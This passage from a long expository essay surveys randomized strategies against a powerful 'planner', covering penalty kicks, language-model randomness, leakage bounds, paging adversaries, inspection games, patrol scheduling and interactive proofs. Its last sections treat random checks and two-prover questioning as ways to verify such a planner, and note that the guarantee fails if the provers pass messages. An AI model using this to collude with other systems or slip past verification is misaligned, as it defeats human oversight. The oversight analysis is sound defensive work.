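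Penalty kicks come closer to the theory. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 kicks from professional football. The scoring rates were:

| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58% | 95% |
| Kick to stronger side | 93% | 70% |

Given these rates, kickers should choose their stronger side 61.5% of the time, and they chose it 60.0% of the time. Goalkeepers should dive to that side 58.0% of the time and did so 57.7% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones.

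It's not clear how far this skill would help against a planner. A player takes few penalties, so even a large bias is hard to detect. Over 40 kicks, a kicker who really favours one side 70% of the time can easily look like one who favours it 60%. The tennis players' excess switching didn't noticeably hurt their results against human receivers, but a planner with a record of every serve could use it. The skill may also be limited to the sport. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, had professional footballers, poker players and bridge players play simple zero-sum games in a laboratory. None of the groups came close to the optimal mixtures, though an earlier experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had found that footballers did.

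AI models have also become good at predicting ordinary choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the model predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than specialized psychological models did. The result shows how regular behaviour usually is, but most of these people had no reason to hide what they would do next, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict someone trying to be unpredictable.

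### How well language models randomize

A language model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, but this helps it randomize only if the probabilities are right. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into helpful assistants. The assistants were worse at picking random numbers, strongly favoring 7, and were almost completely predictable in some rock-paper-scissors situations. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

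von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, show how training can produce this kind of predictability. They gave small models a random seed along with each input and set them tasks such as memorizing a list too long for their memory. Models trained in the usual way, to do well on average, ignored the seed. They always remembered the same parts of a given list, so an adversary who knew the model could ask about the rest. This is what theory predicts, since for any fixed set of cases some fixed seed does at least as well on average as a random one.

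The researchers then changed the training to put much more weight on the cases where a model did worst. The models began to use the seed to vary what they stored, and no list made them fail every time. Running such a model with many seeds and taking the most common answer gave nearly perfect recall. These were small models built for single tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how random commercial chatbots are.

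Both people and language models can avoid the problem by using an outside source of randomness. A person can toss a coin, and a model that can run code can call a random number generator. They then have to follow the result even when it looks wrong, such as when the same side comes up a fifth time in a row.

### Random play with the wrong odds

A good source of randomness doesn't help a player who uses the wrong probabilities. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to find and exploit such mistakes. Most strong poker programs aim for equilibrium play and treat each hand separately, so they don't take full advantage of weak opponents. AlphaExploitem reads a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent. It trained against strong programs, past versions of itself, and deliberately flawed players.

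Many of the flawed players chose at random, but with bad odds. One picked uniformly among the legal moves. Another, the "maniac", raised 95% of the time whatever its cards were. The main test was Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and the researchers measured winnings in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. They also ran the same program with the record of past hands hidden:

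| Opponents in Leduc poker | With past hands | Past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed players used in training | +1.10 per hand | +0.54 per hand |
| Flawed players it had never met | +1.16 per hand | +0.52 per hand |

So about half of the program's winnings came from studying the particular opponent. It did as well against new opponents as against familiar ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognize types of mistake. It won the most from reckless players and little from very cautious ones. It lost slightly against an equilibrium strategy, which gave it nothing to exploit.

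Murgoci and colleagues tested the program only on Leduc and an even simpler three-card game, and never against people. Nearly all of the flawed players also kept the same strategy throughout, which makes them easier to study than an opponent who notices the losses and adapts. A person who notices could in principle play safely by switching to the equilibrium strategy, but in poker, flipping a coin isn't enough to do this. The strategy sets different odds for each combination of cards and bets, and Murgoci and colleagues needed a computer to find those odds even for a six-card deck.

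## What a planner gains by seeing part of the random choice

A player who randomizes with the right odds and a perfect coin can still lose if the planner learns something about how the coin landed. The planner might have an informer or a hidden microphone, or it might notice which way a goalkeeper is leaning. Alon and colleagues, who use industrial espionage as their example, worked out how much damage a given amount of leaked information can do.

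In their model, the weaker side either succeeds or fails, so the value of the game is the weaker side's chance of success when both sides play as well as they can. The weaker side picks a mixed strategy and draws an action from it. Before replying, the planner gets true answers to *b* yes-or-no questions about that action. Each answer is one bit, and the questions can be about anything in the action, such as whether the guard is north of the river.

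### Games the weaker side nearly always wins

Suppose a fugitive hides in one of 1,024 places, chosen at random, and the planner has time to search only one. Without leakage, the fugitive escapes 1,023 times in 1,024. Each well-chosen question halves the number of places the planner has to consider:

| Bits leaked | Places left | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
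| 5 | 32 | 96.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% |

The planner needs ten bits to identify the fugitive's place. The first five lower the fugitive's chance of escape by only about three percentage points, but the tenth lowers it by fifty.

Alon and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every game of this kind with a value close to 1. Write the value as 1 − ε, so that ε is the planner's chance of winning without leakage. The weaker side can then keep a chance of success of at least

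1 − 2ᵇε

by playing the mixture that was best without leakage. To see why, note that *b* answers can come out in 2ᵇ ways, and the planner has one reply ready for each. If it used any one of these replies every time, it would win with probability at most ε. Saving the reply for certain answers can't make it win more often than that. With 2ᵇ replies, the planner's total chance of winning is therefore at most 2ᵇε.

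There is also a limit on how much the weaker side can keep. Whatever mixture it uses, its chance of success is at most

e<sup>−2ᵇε</sup>

if the planner knows the mixture when it chooses its questions. The planner starts by finding a reply that beats the mixture with probability at least ε. It sets aside the actions that this reply beats and looks at the rest. Some other reply must beat those with probability at least ε, because otherwise the weaker side could have used them alone to get more than the value of the game. The planner goes on in this way until it has 2ᵇ replies. The chance that none of them beats the action drawn is at most (1 − ε) multiplied by itself 2ᵇ times, which is less than the expression above. The planner then needs only to ask which of its replies to use, and *b* questions are enough for that.

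In any game with the same value as the hiding game, the weaker side still has about a 97% chance of winning after five bits of its random choice leak. After ten bits, its chance can be as high as 37% in some games, though the fugitive in the hiding game has no chance. After twelve, its chance is below 2% in every such game. The weaker side is fairly safe while the number of leaked bits is well below log₂(1/ε), which is ten here, and nearly helpless when the number is a few bits above it.

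### Games with even odds

Leakage does much more damage when the weaker side starts with a smaller chance. Suppose the value is 1/2. Some reply beats at least half of the weaker side's mixture, and another beats at least half of what remains. With one leaked bit, the planner knows which of the two to use, so the weaker side succeeds at most 1/4 of the time. With two bits, the planner can choose among four replies, and the limit falls to 1/16. Each further bit squares the limit, so three bits reduce it to 1/256.

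The weaker side may do worse than this limit. In matching pennies, one bit reveals how the coin landed, so the planner wins every round. But Alon and colleagues show that the limit is nearly exact for some large games, including most games in which a coin toss decides the winner for each pair of actions.

Having many actions gives the weaker side little protection. If the value is 1/2 and the weaker side chooses among a million actions, the planner needs about 20 bits to identify the action but only five to beat it every time. If the weaker side picks evenly, its chance of success must be a whole number of millionths. Five bits push that chance below one in four billion, so it must be zero. The planner therefore has 32 replies that together beat all million actions, and its questions only have to identify one that works. Five bits would also be enough against a billion actions.

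### Playing differently because of a leak

When the game's value is close to 1, the weaker side can keep using its ordinary mixture and lose little to a small leak. In other games, that mixture may be a bad choice if information leaks. Alon and colleagues give an example in which the weaker side has nine actions. Its best strategy without leakage is to toss a coin between two of them, which succeeds half the time. One leaked bit reveals its choice, so it always loses. If it picks evenly among the other seven, it succeeds only 3/7 of the time without leakage, but at least 1/7 of the time when one bit leaks.

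The defender of two sites, worth 3 and 1, may have to stop randomizing if the attacker can learn where the guard is. Guarding the valuable site three quarters of the time limits the expected loss to 0.75 if the attacker knows only the odds. An attacker who always learns the guard's position will take the other site, which raises the expected loss to 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. The defender would lose only 1 by guarding the valuable site every time. Randomizing is still better than that if the attacker learns the guard's position less than a third of the time.

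Adjusting to a leak takes still more planning. Alon and colleagues show that the weaker side can compute its best mixture efficiently when the number of leaked bits is fixed. If that number can grow with the game, even estimating what the best mixture achieves is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Finding the best questions for the planner to ask is also NP-hard in general.

### Whether the planner must choose its questions first

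If part of the random choice leaks, it can matter a great deal whether the planner sees the weaker side's mixture before choosing its questions, although without leakage, seeing that mixture before choosing its own mixture makes no difference.

If the planner's only source of information is a camera fixed on one corridor, and the weaker side knows where it points, the weaker side can choose at random among routes that look the same to the camera. The planner then learns nothing from the footage that it couldn't have predicted, but the weaker side has fewer routes to choose from.

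In the hiding game, this precaution doesn't help. If five questions divide the 1,024 places into 32 groups of 32, a fugitive who always hides in the same group still has a 1 in 32 chance of being found. But Alon and colleagues prove that in some very large games the weaker side loses almost nothing by taking the precaution. Whatever questions the planner asks, at least one group of actions that give the same answers is nearly as good for the weaker side as the full set. A weaker side that started with a value of 1/2 keeps nearly all of it, whereas one bit would have cut it to 1/4 or less if the planner had seen the mixture first.

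This protection fails once the number of leaked bits is slightly above the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of actions. The planner then wins every time, even if it has to choose its questions first. The threshold grows slowly, from about 4.3 bits for a million actions to about 4.9 bits for a billion.

The planner can also remove the protection by choosing its questions at random. Even if the weaker side knows how likely each question is, it can no longer pick actions that all give the same answers to the questions actually asked. Alon and colleagues note that, by the minimax theorem, the planner then does as well as if it had seen the mixture first.

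### Opponents who see only earlier draws

An opponent who sees each random choice only after replying to it can still benefit if the choice continues to matter. A fugitive who picked a hiding place at random last week and is still there may be caught once the opponent learns where it is. The delay makes the information useless in matching pennies, because past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one.

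Computer scientists have studied this difference in online algorithms, which must respond to each request without knowing the next. The standard example is paging. A computer has a small fast memory that holds *k* pages of data and a large slow memory that holds the rest. When a program requests a page that isn't in the fast memory, a page fault occurs, and the computer has to remove a page to make room. An algorithm for choosing which page to remove has a competitive ratio of *c* if it always causes at most *c* times as many faults as the best algorithm that knows every request in advance, plus a fixed number.

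No fixed rule can achieve a ratio below *k*. Suppose the program uses *k* + 1 pages, so that exactly one is always missing from the fast memory. An adversary who knows the rule can always request the missing page, so every request causes a fault. Someone who knew the requests in advance would remove the page whose next use was furthest away and have at most one fault in every *k* requests. The common rule of removing the least recently used page achieves a ratio of exactly *k*.

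A random rule can do far better if the adversary can't see its choices. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) describes a method that marks each page when the program requests it. When the method needs room, it removes a random unmarked page. If every page in the fast memory is marked when a fault occurs, it first erases all the marks. Its ratio is at most twice the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*. More complicated methods achieve the sum itself, which is the best possible ratio and is roughly the natural logarithm of *k*. For a memory of 1,000 pages, randomness reduces the best ratio from 1,000 to about 7.5.

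This gain depends on what the adversary sees. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish three kinds of adversary, all of whom know the algorithm. An oblivious adversary has to write down every request before the algorithm starts. An adaptive online adversary sees the algorithm's response to each request before making the next one, but has to serve the same requests itself as it goes along, and the ratio compares the two sides' costs. An adaptive offline adversary also sees each response, but can wait until the end and then work out the cheapest way it could have served them all. The best ratios for paging with 1,000 pages are:

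| Adversary | Best fixed rule | Best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 1,000 | about 7.5 |
| Adaptive online | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adaptive offline | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Randomness gives no benefit against either adaptive adversary, even though neither can predict future random choices. An adversary who has seen which pages were removed knows which page is missing now and can request it.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomness never improves the best possible ratio against the adaptive offline adversary, in paging or any similar problem with a finite set of possible responses. Their proof treats the problem as a game in which the adversary makes requests, the algorithm responds, and both see everything that has happened. For any target ratio, if the adversary can force a worse one however the algorithm responds, it can also do so against a random algorithm, because it has a strategy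 for every response the algorithm might draw. Otherwise, the algorithm always has a response that keeps the target achievable, and a fixed rule can pick that response each time.

An adversary that foresaw every random draw would be at least as hard to beat as one that didn't. Once the draws are known, a random algorithm behaves like a fixed one, so the adversary can choose the requests that are worst for it.

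Randomizing can do worse than a fixed rule against an adversary that sees everything. Removing a page completely at random gives a ratio of *k* against the adaptive online adversary, the same as the best fixed rule. But the adaptive offline adversary can force this rule's ratio up to *k* times the sum above, or about 7,500 for a memory of 1,000 pages. Removing the least recently used page never gives a ratio above 1,000 for the same memory.

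However, the weaker side may be unable to find a good fixed rule even if one exists. Ben-David and colleagues cite a result by Deng and Mahajan, who constructed a problem in which a computer program that makes random choices achieves a ratio of 1, while no program without them achieves any finite ratio. So randomness may help someone who can't work out the right response.

### Predictors in decision theory

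Philosophers have considered the extreme case of leakage, in which a predictor knows what people will choose before they choose it. In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), a man meets Death, who looks surprised and says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death schedules his appointments weeks in advance, using highly reliable predictions.

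The story is a problem for causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about. Death's destination is already in the book, so the man cannot change it. But if he is confident that he will stay in Damascus, he should expect Death there and would do better to leave, and if he is confident that he will leave, he would do better to stay.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) considers a version of the story in which survival is worth $1,000 and the trip to Aleppo costs $1. On one account of causal decision theory, a traveller who keeps reconsidering ends up indifferent between the two cities, giving a 50.05% chance to staying and a 49.95% chance to leaving. The traveller might then choose by a mental coin toss at those odds, but the paper assumes that the toss only seems random to the traveller and that Death can predict it. The traveller therefore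 dies every time, and also loses the $1 travel cost nearly half the time.

In Arif Ahmed's version, the traveller can pay to toss a coin that Death can't predict, but causal decision theory does not recommend doing so. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces the argument. Suppose survival is worth 10, the toss costs a small amount Δ, and the traveller thinks Death is in Damascus with probability *x*. Going to Aleppo is worth 10*x* and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − *x*). At least one of these is 5 or more, while the toss is worth only 5 − Δ. So a traveller who follows causal decision theory never pays for the toss, even though it would halve the chance of dying.

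Some defenders of the theory reply that the traveller doesn't need to buy anything. The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that a person who is exactly undecided has to break the tie somehow, and that this may work as well as a coin. Whether it does depends on what Death can predict. If Death can predict neither the coin nor how the traveller breaks ties, being undecided gives the same even chance for free. If Death can predict only the coin, being undecided is better. If Death can predict only the tie-breaking, the coin is worth buying. If Death can predict both, neither helps.

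Lu doubts that Death could predict how the traveller breaks the tie, because even an exact copy of the traveller's reasoning would end up indifferent. But an indifferent person may still choose by habit, and Hagelbarger's and Shannon's machines exploited such habits, so a traveller facing a much better predictor would be safer with a real coin.

Lu also argues that randomizing makes sense only if it can still affect the prediction. In one of Lu's examples, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that gives a small electric shock and sends the ball to a random side. Using it at the last moment is clearly a good idea, because the kicker's muscles and face then can't show where the ball will go. In another example, the goalkeeper decides where to dive as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the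 kicker should not use the gadget in this case, since it can't change where the goalkeeper will dive.

But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut, kickers who use the gadget will score about fifty times as often as those who don't. Lu concedes that followers of causal decision theory would do badly against Ahmed's Death, but blames the situation rather than the theory. For a weaker side that mainly wants to survive, the success rates are the better guide. It can also avoid the dispute by committing to a random choice before the prediction is made. A traveller who commits to a coin toss this early has a good reason to do so even under causal decision theory, because the commitment affects what Death can predict.

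A predictor can punish people for randomizing at all. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the original version adds that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will decide by tossing a coin. If the predictions are right, people who take only the closed box get $1,000,000, people who take both get $1,000, and people who toss a coin average only $500.

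Arbital objects that, under this rule, people are judged by how they decide and not only by what they choose. But a planner that controls the rewards may judge people that way, and it only has to predict that you will toss a coin, not how the coin will land. That prediction doesn't help it in matching pennies, where the stakes are fixed and it can gain only what you lose. It does help when the planner can offer or withhold something, as a bank can refuse a loan to anyone who might toss a coin to decide whether to repay it.

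## Random inspections and random tests

An inspector who can visit only some sites is in much the same position as the defender who could guard only one of two, but the inspector can also punish violators. Getting caught leaves a violator worse off than complying would have, so a few random visits can deter violations at many sites.

### When random inspections deter

Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of *g*, the inspector catches a violator with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. A violation is then worth *g* − *pF* on average, while obeying the rule is worth zero. Anyone who goes by average results will obey if

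*pF* > *g*

For example, if a market stall can make $20 a day by selling a banned fish and the fine is $200, the inspector needs a more than 10% chance of visiting each stall each day to make selling it unprofitable on average. Picking 11 stalls out of 100 at random each day is enough. Visiting the same 11 every day would leave the other 89 free to sell the fish.

Cleverness doesn't help the violator here, because a planner that knows the odds will do this sum and obey, whereas a careless stallholder may not. But no schedule works if the gain is larger than the penalty. A planner that gains $300 a day from a violation would come out ahead even if it paid the $200 fine every day. Inspectors can also miss violations. If visits uncover only half of them, the inspector needs to visit each stall more than 20% of the time.

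### The advantage of committing first

In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by announcing a good mixture in advance. Inspections are not zero-sum, because both sides can lose at once, and announcing the mixture can bring a large gain.

Suppose each visit costs the inspector $10 and prevents $100 of harm if the stall was going to sell that day. If the inspector can't commit to how often to visit, the stalls won't all keep obeying. Once they all obeyed, the inspector would save money by staying home, and the stalls would start selling again. In equilibrium, each stall sells 10% of the time, which makes a visit just worth its cost, and the inspector visits 10% of the time, which makes selling just worth the risk. The inspector loses an average of $10 per stall per day. An inspector who can commit to visiting 11% of the time deters every sale and spends an average of $1.10 per stall per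 day.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in the handbook chapter *Inspection games*, call this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. Staying bound is difficult because once nobody is selling, every visit looks like a waste of $10. A patient planner may wait for the inspector to give up. The inspector can make the commitment more believable by having a machine make the random draw, or by letting everyone count the visits.

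A game in which one player commits first and the other responds is a Stackelberg game. Pita, Jain and colleagues give a small example in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, with the leader's result first in each cell:

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If they move at the same time, the leader plays A, which is better than B whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C, and the leader gets 2. A leader who commits to B gets 3, because the follower then prefers D. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between A and B, the follower still prefers D, which is worth 1 on average against 0.5 for C, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader does best by committing to play A just under two thirds of the time, which earns almost 3.67 on average.

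However, this gain depends on knowing what the follower wants. If the follower always plays C, the leader who tosses the coin gets only 1.5, less than A would have earned without commitment. The minimax guarantee in a zero-sum game does not require this knowledge. A planner that can mislead the leader about its preferences may therefore benefit from the leader's commitment.

### Airports, flights and harbours

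The police at Los Angeles airport have too few officers to put a checkpoint on every road into the airport at all times. They used to rotate the checkpoints, with some random changes. But Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, found that the old schedules never put a checkpoint in the same place two days in a row, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on a road could count on there being none there the next day.

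In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR to place the checkpoints, and that November to schedule dog patrols in the terminals. ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game against several possible types of attacker. It calculates how often to cover each target, given what an attack there would be worth to each side, and then draws a schedule at random. Officers can overrule the schedule, but the program warns them if their changes make it much worse.

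The calculation extends the deterrence condition to many targets. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, an attacker gains 30 by striking an uncovered target and loses 10 by striking a covered one, so the police have to cover it more than three quarters of the time to deter an attack. If they can't deter attacks on every target, the program computes the schedule under which the attacker's best choice does the least harm.

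The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, began a pilot of a related program, IRIS, in October 2009. The US Coast Guard followed in 2011 with PROTECT, which schedules patrol boats in the port of Boston. PROTECT is designed for attackers who usually choose good targets but sometimes make mistakes. That may be a realistic assumption about human attackers, but it would be a risky one about a planner.

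Nobody has shown in a controlled trial that these systems prevent attacks. Jain and colleagues explain that a trial would have to alternate between old and new schedules for months while everything else stayed the same, and that attackers might react to the changes themselves. They relied mainly on simulations. In simulations using the airport's figures, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal odds, but the simulated attackers behaved as the model assumes.

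The arrest records are harder to interpret. Checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but the number of checkpoints also changed. Finding more offenders might mean the checkpoints deterred fewer people. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and did not release the details. In Boston, the Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers study the patrols before and after the change. The team judged the new patrols a better deterrent, but this was an expert opinion about attacks nobody attempted.

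### Drunk drivers and fish sellers

Researchers can learn more from offences that happen every day. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run with the police at 223 stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where checks for drunk driving had been very rare. Some stations held evening checkpoints only at the best spot for catching drunk drivers, some moved them at random among the three best spots, and some held none. The stations with checkpoints held one to three a week.

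Accidents at night fell by 35% and deaths by 36% where the checkpoints moved, though the figure for deaths is less certain. Neither changed significantly where the checkpoints stayed in one place. (The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% for moving checkpoints, but in the text those are the averages for all stations that held checkpoints of either kind.) A typical station had about three night accidents every hundred days, so a fall of 35% is about one fewer accident in that time.

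Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often the police checked the same spot, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night, and this did not happen with moving checkpoints. Some drivers may have changed when they drove instead of which route they took. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% where checkpoints moved, although that increase could be due to chance.

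The best schedule may concentrate checkpoints on one road rather than rotate them evenly. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to compare other policies. If drivers had known from the start how intense and how long the campaign would be, the best policy would have been a 20-day campaign with 90% of the checkpoints on the favourite road.

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested surprise inspections on vendors in Chile who were trying to evade them. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduce. Vendors move between street markets on different days of the week in groups called circuits. The researchers assigned 39 circuits to inspections on a regular schedule, 44 to inspections on varying days, and 23 to none. A vendor caught selling fresh hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales,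 the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake.

Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for predictable visits, a drop that could be due to chance. Under the predictable schedule, vendors kept selling hake in the markets and on the days that inspectors didn't visit.

The vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some hid the hake in a cooler. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, a story inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks, while stalls far from any inspected market used neither.

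These tricks raise the number of visits needed for deterrence. The stall makes $20 a day and risks a $200 fine. If hiding the fish costs $2 in lost trade and fools the inspector 70% of the time, each visit brings an average fine of $60. The inspector then has to visit on more than 30% of days, up from 10%, to make hidden sales unprofitable.

Vendors also learn from each visit what inspectors look for. Weekly visits to a circuit reduced sales by 16 points, and more frequent visits by only 7. The difference could be chance, but it fits Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, in which vendors find loopholes sooner when visits are more frequent. A planner would probably find them sooner than a vendor would, so its inspectors should vary what they check as well as when they visit.

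More inspections can still help when there are very few at first. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared the official costs of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia with independent engineers' estimates. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of money missing by eight percentage points. This is evidence for raising *p*, but not for surprise, because the audits became certain.

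Olken also tried getting more villagers to take part in monitoring. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of the spending, so it had little effect overall. One possible reason is that each villager left the work to the others.

### Why the response should be predictable

Random timing works because the violator knows what will follow if the inspector finds something. Suppose the inspector also punishes people who have obeyed, with probability *w*. Obeying then costs *wF* on average, and the deterrence condition becomes

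(*p* − *w*)*F* > *g*

A stall owner who could gain $20 by breaking a sales ban will obey it if selling carries a 15% chance of a $200 fine, an expected penalty of $30. But if owners who obey also have a 10% chance of being fined, selling adds only $10 to the expected penalty, and the owner will sell.

Political leaders have sometimes tried to gain leverage by seeming irrational, an approach Richard Nixon called the madman theory. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) argue in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* that it usually fails. In 1969 Nixon secretly put some US nuclear forces on alert, hoping to scare the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. The Soviets noticed the alert but didn't know its purpose. In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (2025), Seitz and Talmadge add that Moscow may have connected it with the Soviet border conflict with China.

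If others believe a leader is mad, they also see no reason to think that giving in will help. In an example that Seitz and Talmadge borrow from the political scientist Reid Pauly, people have good reason to obey a police officer who says "Stop or I'll shoot", but less reason if she adds that she may shoot anyway. Seitz and Talmadge suggest that this is partly why the United States attacked Libya in 1986 and Iraq in 2003 instead of making concessions. Those cases are weak evidence about a weaker side's threats, because the United States was much stronger than either country and was able to attack.

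The penalty can still be random, as long as it depends on the violation. A 50% chance of a $400 fine deters a violator who cares only about the average fine as well as a guaranteed $200 fine does. Nuclear brinkmanship uses the same idea. Even if nobody believes a leader would start a nuclear war on purpose, a crisis that might get out of control can still put pressure on an opponent, as long as the opponent knows how to end it.

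### Checking a calculation with random numbers

Random checks can also verify a planner's work, with mathematical guarantees stronger than any field experiment can give. Suppose a planner multiplies two large tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, and says the answer is *C*. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with far less computation.

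The verifier tosses a coin for each column of *C* to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. It then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two always agree. Take this example, in which the last entry of *C* should be 50:

| *A* | *B* | Claimed *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 |

If *r* is (1, 1), then *B* times *r* is (11, 15), and *A* times that is (41, 93). But *C* times *r* is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects the answer. If *r* is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. The test catches this error whenever the second coin comes up 1, which is half the time.

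The test catches any wrong answer at least half the time. If an entry in *C* is wrong, changing the coin for its column from 0 to 1, with the other coins fixed, changes the gap between the two sides in that entry's row by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero in both cases. With 20 separate lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For the 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to compute the answer.

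The guarantee holds however clever the planner is, as long as it must hand over *C* before the verifier tosses the coins and can't keep resubmitting wrong answers until one passes. If the planner knew the 20 lists in advance, it could change *C* in a way that none of them would reveal. To catch every possible error with fixed lists, the verifier would need 1,000 of them, and using them all would take more work than doing the multiplication.

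### Questioning an all-powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier can't check answers to problems outside PSPACE, so the theorem is called IP = PSPACE.

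One problem in PSPACE is deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A planner could therefore prove to a weak player that a position is winning, even if the player could never have worked that out alone.

The central step checks a sum that has too many terms to add up. In a small example, the formula *x* + 2*y* + *xy* is summed over every combination in which *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, but the prover claims that it is 8.

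1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* that gives the total over both values of *y*. The true one is 3*x* + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 5, which add up to 7, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover sends 4*x* + 2 instead, whose values add up to 8.
2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 42 and the true one gives 32. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the prover had no more than a 1 in 101 chance that they would agree. It now has to defend another false claim, that the total is 42 when *x* is 10.
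3. The prover sends a formula in *y* to support this, say 22*y* + 10. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7, and works out the original formula itself. The result is 94, but the prover's formula gives 164, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Each round removes one variable, so checking a sum over 100 variables takes only 100 rounds, even though the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Shamir's proof turns any problem in PSPACE into sums and products of this kind, with extra steps to keep the formulas short.

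Without randomness, the conversation is no better than a written proof. A prover that can predict every question can write out the whole exchange in advance, and the verifier can read it alone. The verifier can then check only problems in NP, whose solutions have short proofs. Computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

The prover can see each random number, but only after sending the answer that the number will test. In the example, a prover that knew the verifier would pick 10 could have sent a false line that passes through the true value at 10. The method also needs a claim that can be stated exactly in mathematics, and a planner's forecast that a new law will reduce poverty can't be.

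### Two provers and AI debate

A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers who can't communicate, as detectives do with suspects. Suppose the provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the regions on either side. It then asks the second prover for the colour of one of those regions, chosen by a coin toss.

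If no such colouring exists, any plan the provers agree on beforehand must have the second prover give the same colour to both sides of some border. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, and at least one of them will contradict the second prover's plan. The coin toss exposes the contradiction at least half the time. On a map with 1,000 borders, the verifier therefore has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching the lie in each round, and will almost certainly catch it within 20,000 rounds. A single prover who heard all the questions could avoid detection by inventing two different colours each time and repeating one of them.

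László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that two separated provers can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in NEXP. This class includes colouring problems on maps so large that nobody could write the colouring down. The provers can be two copies of the same planner and needn't be rivals, but the guarantee no longer holds if they find a way to pass messages.

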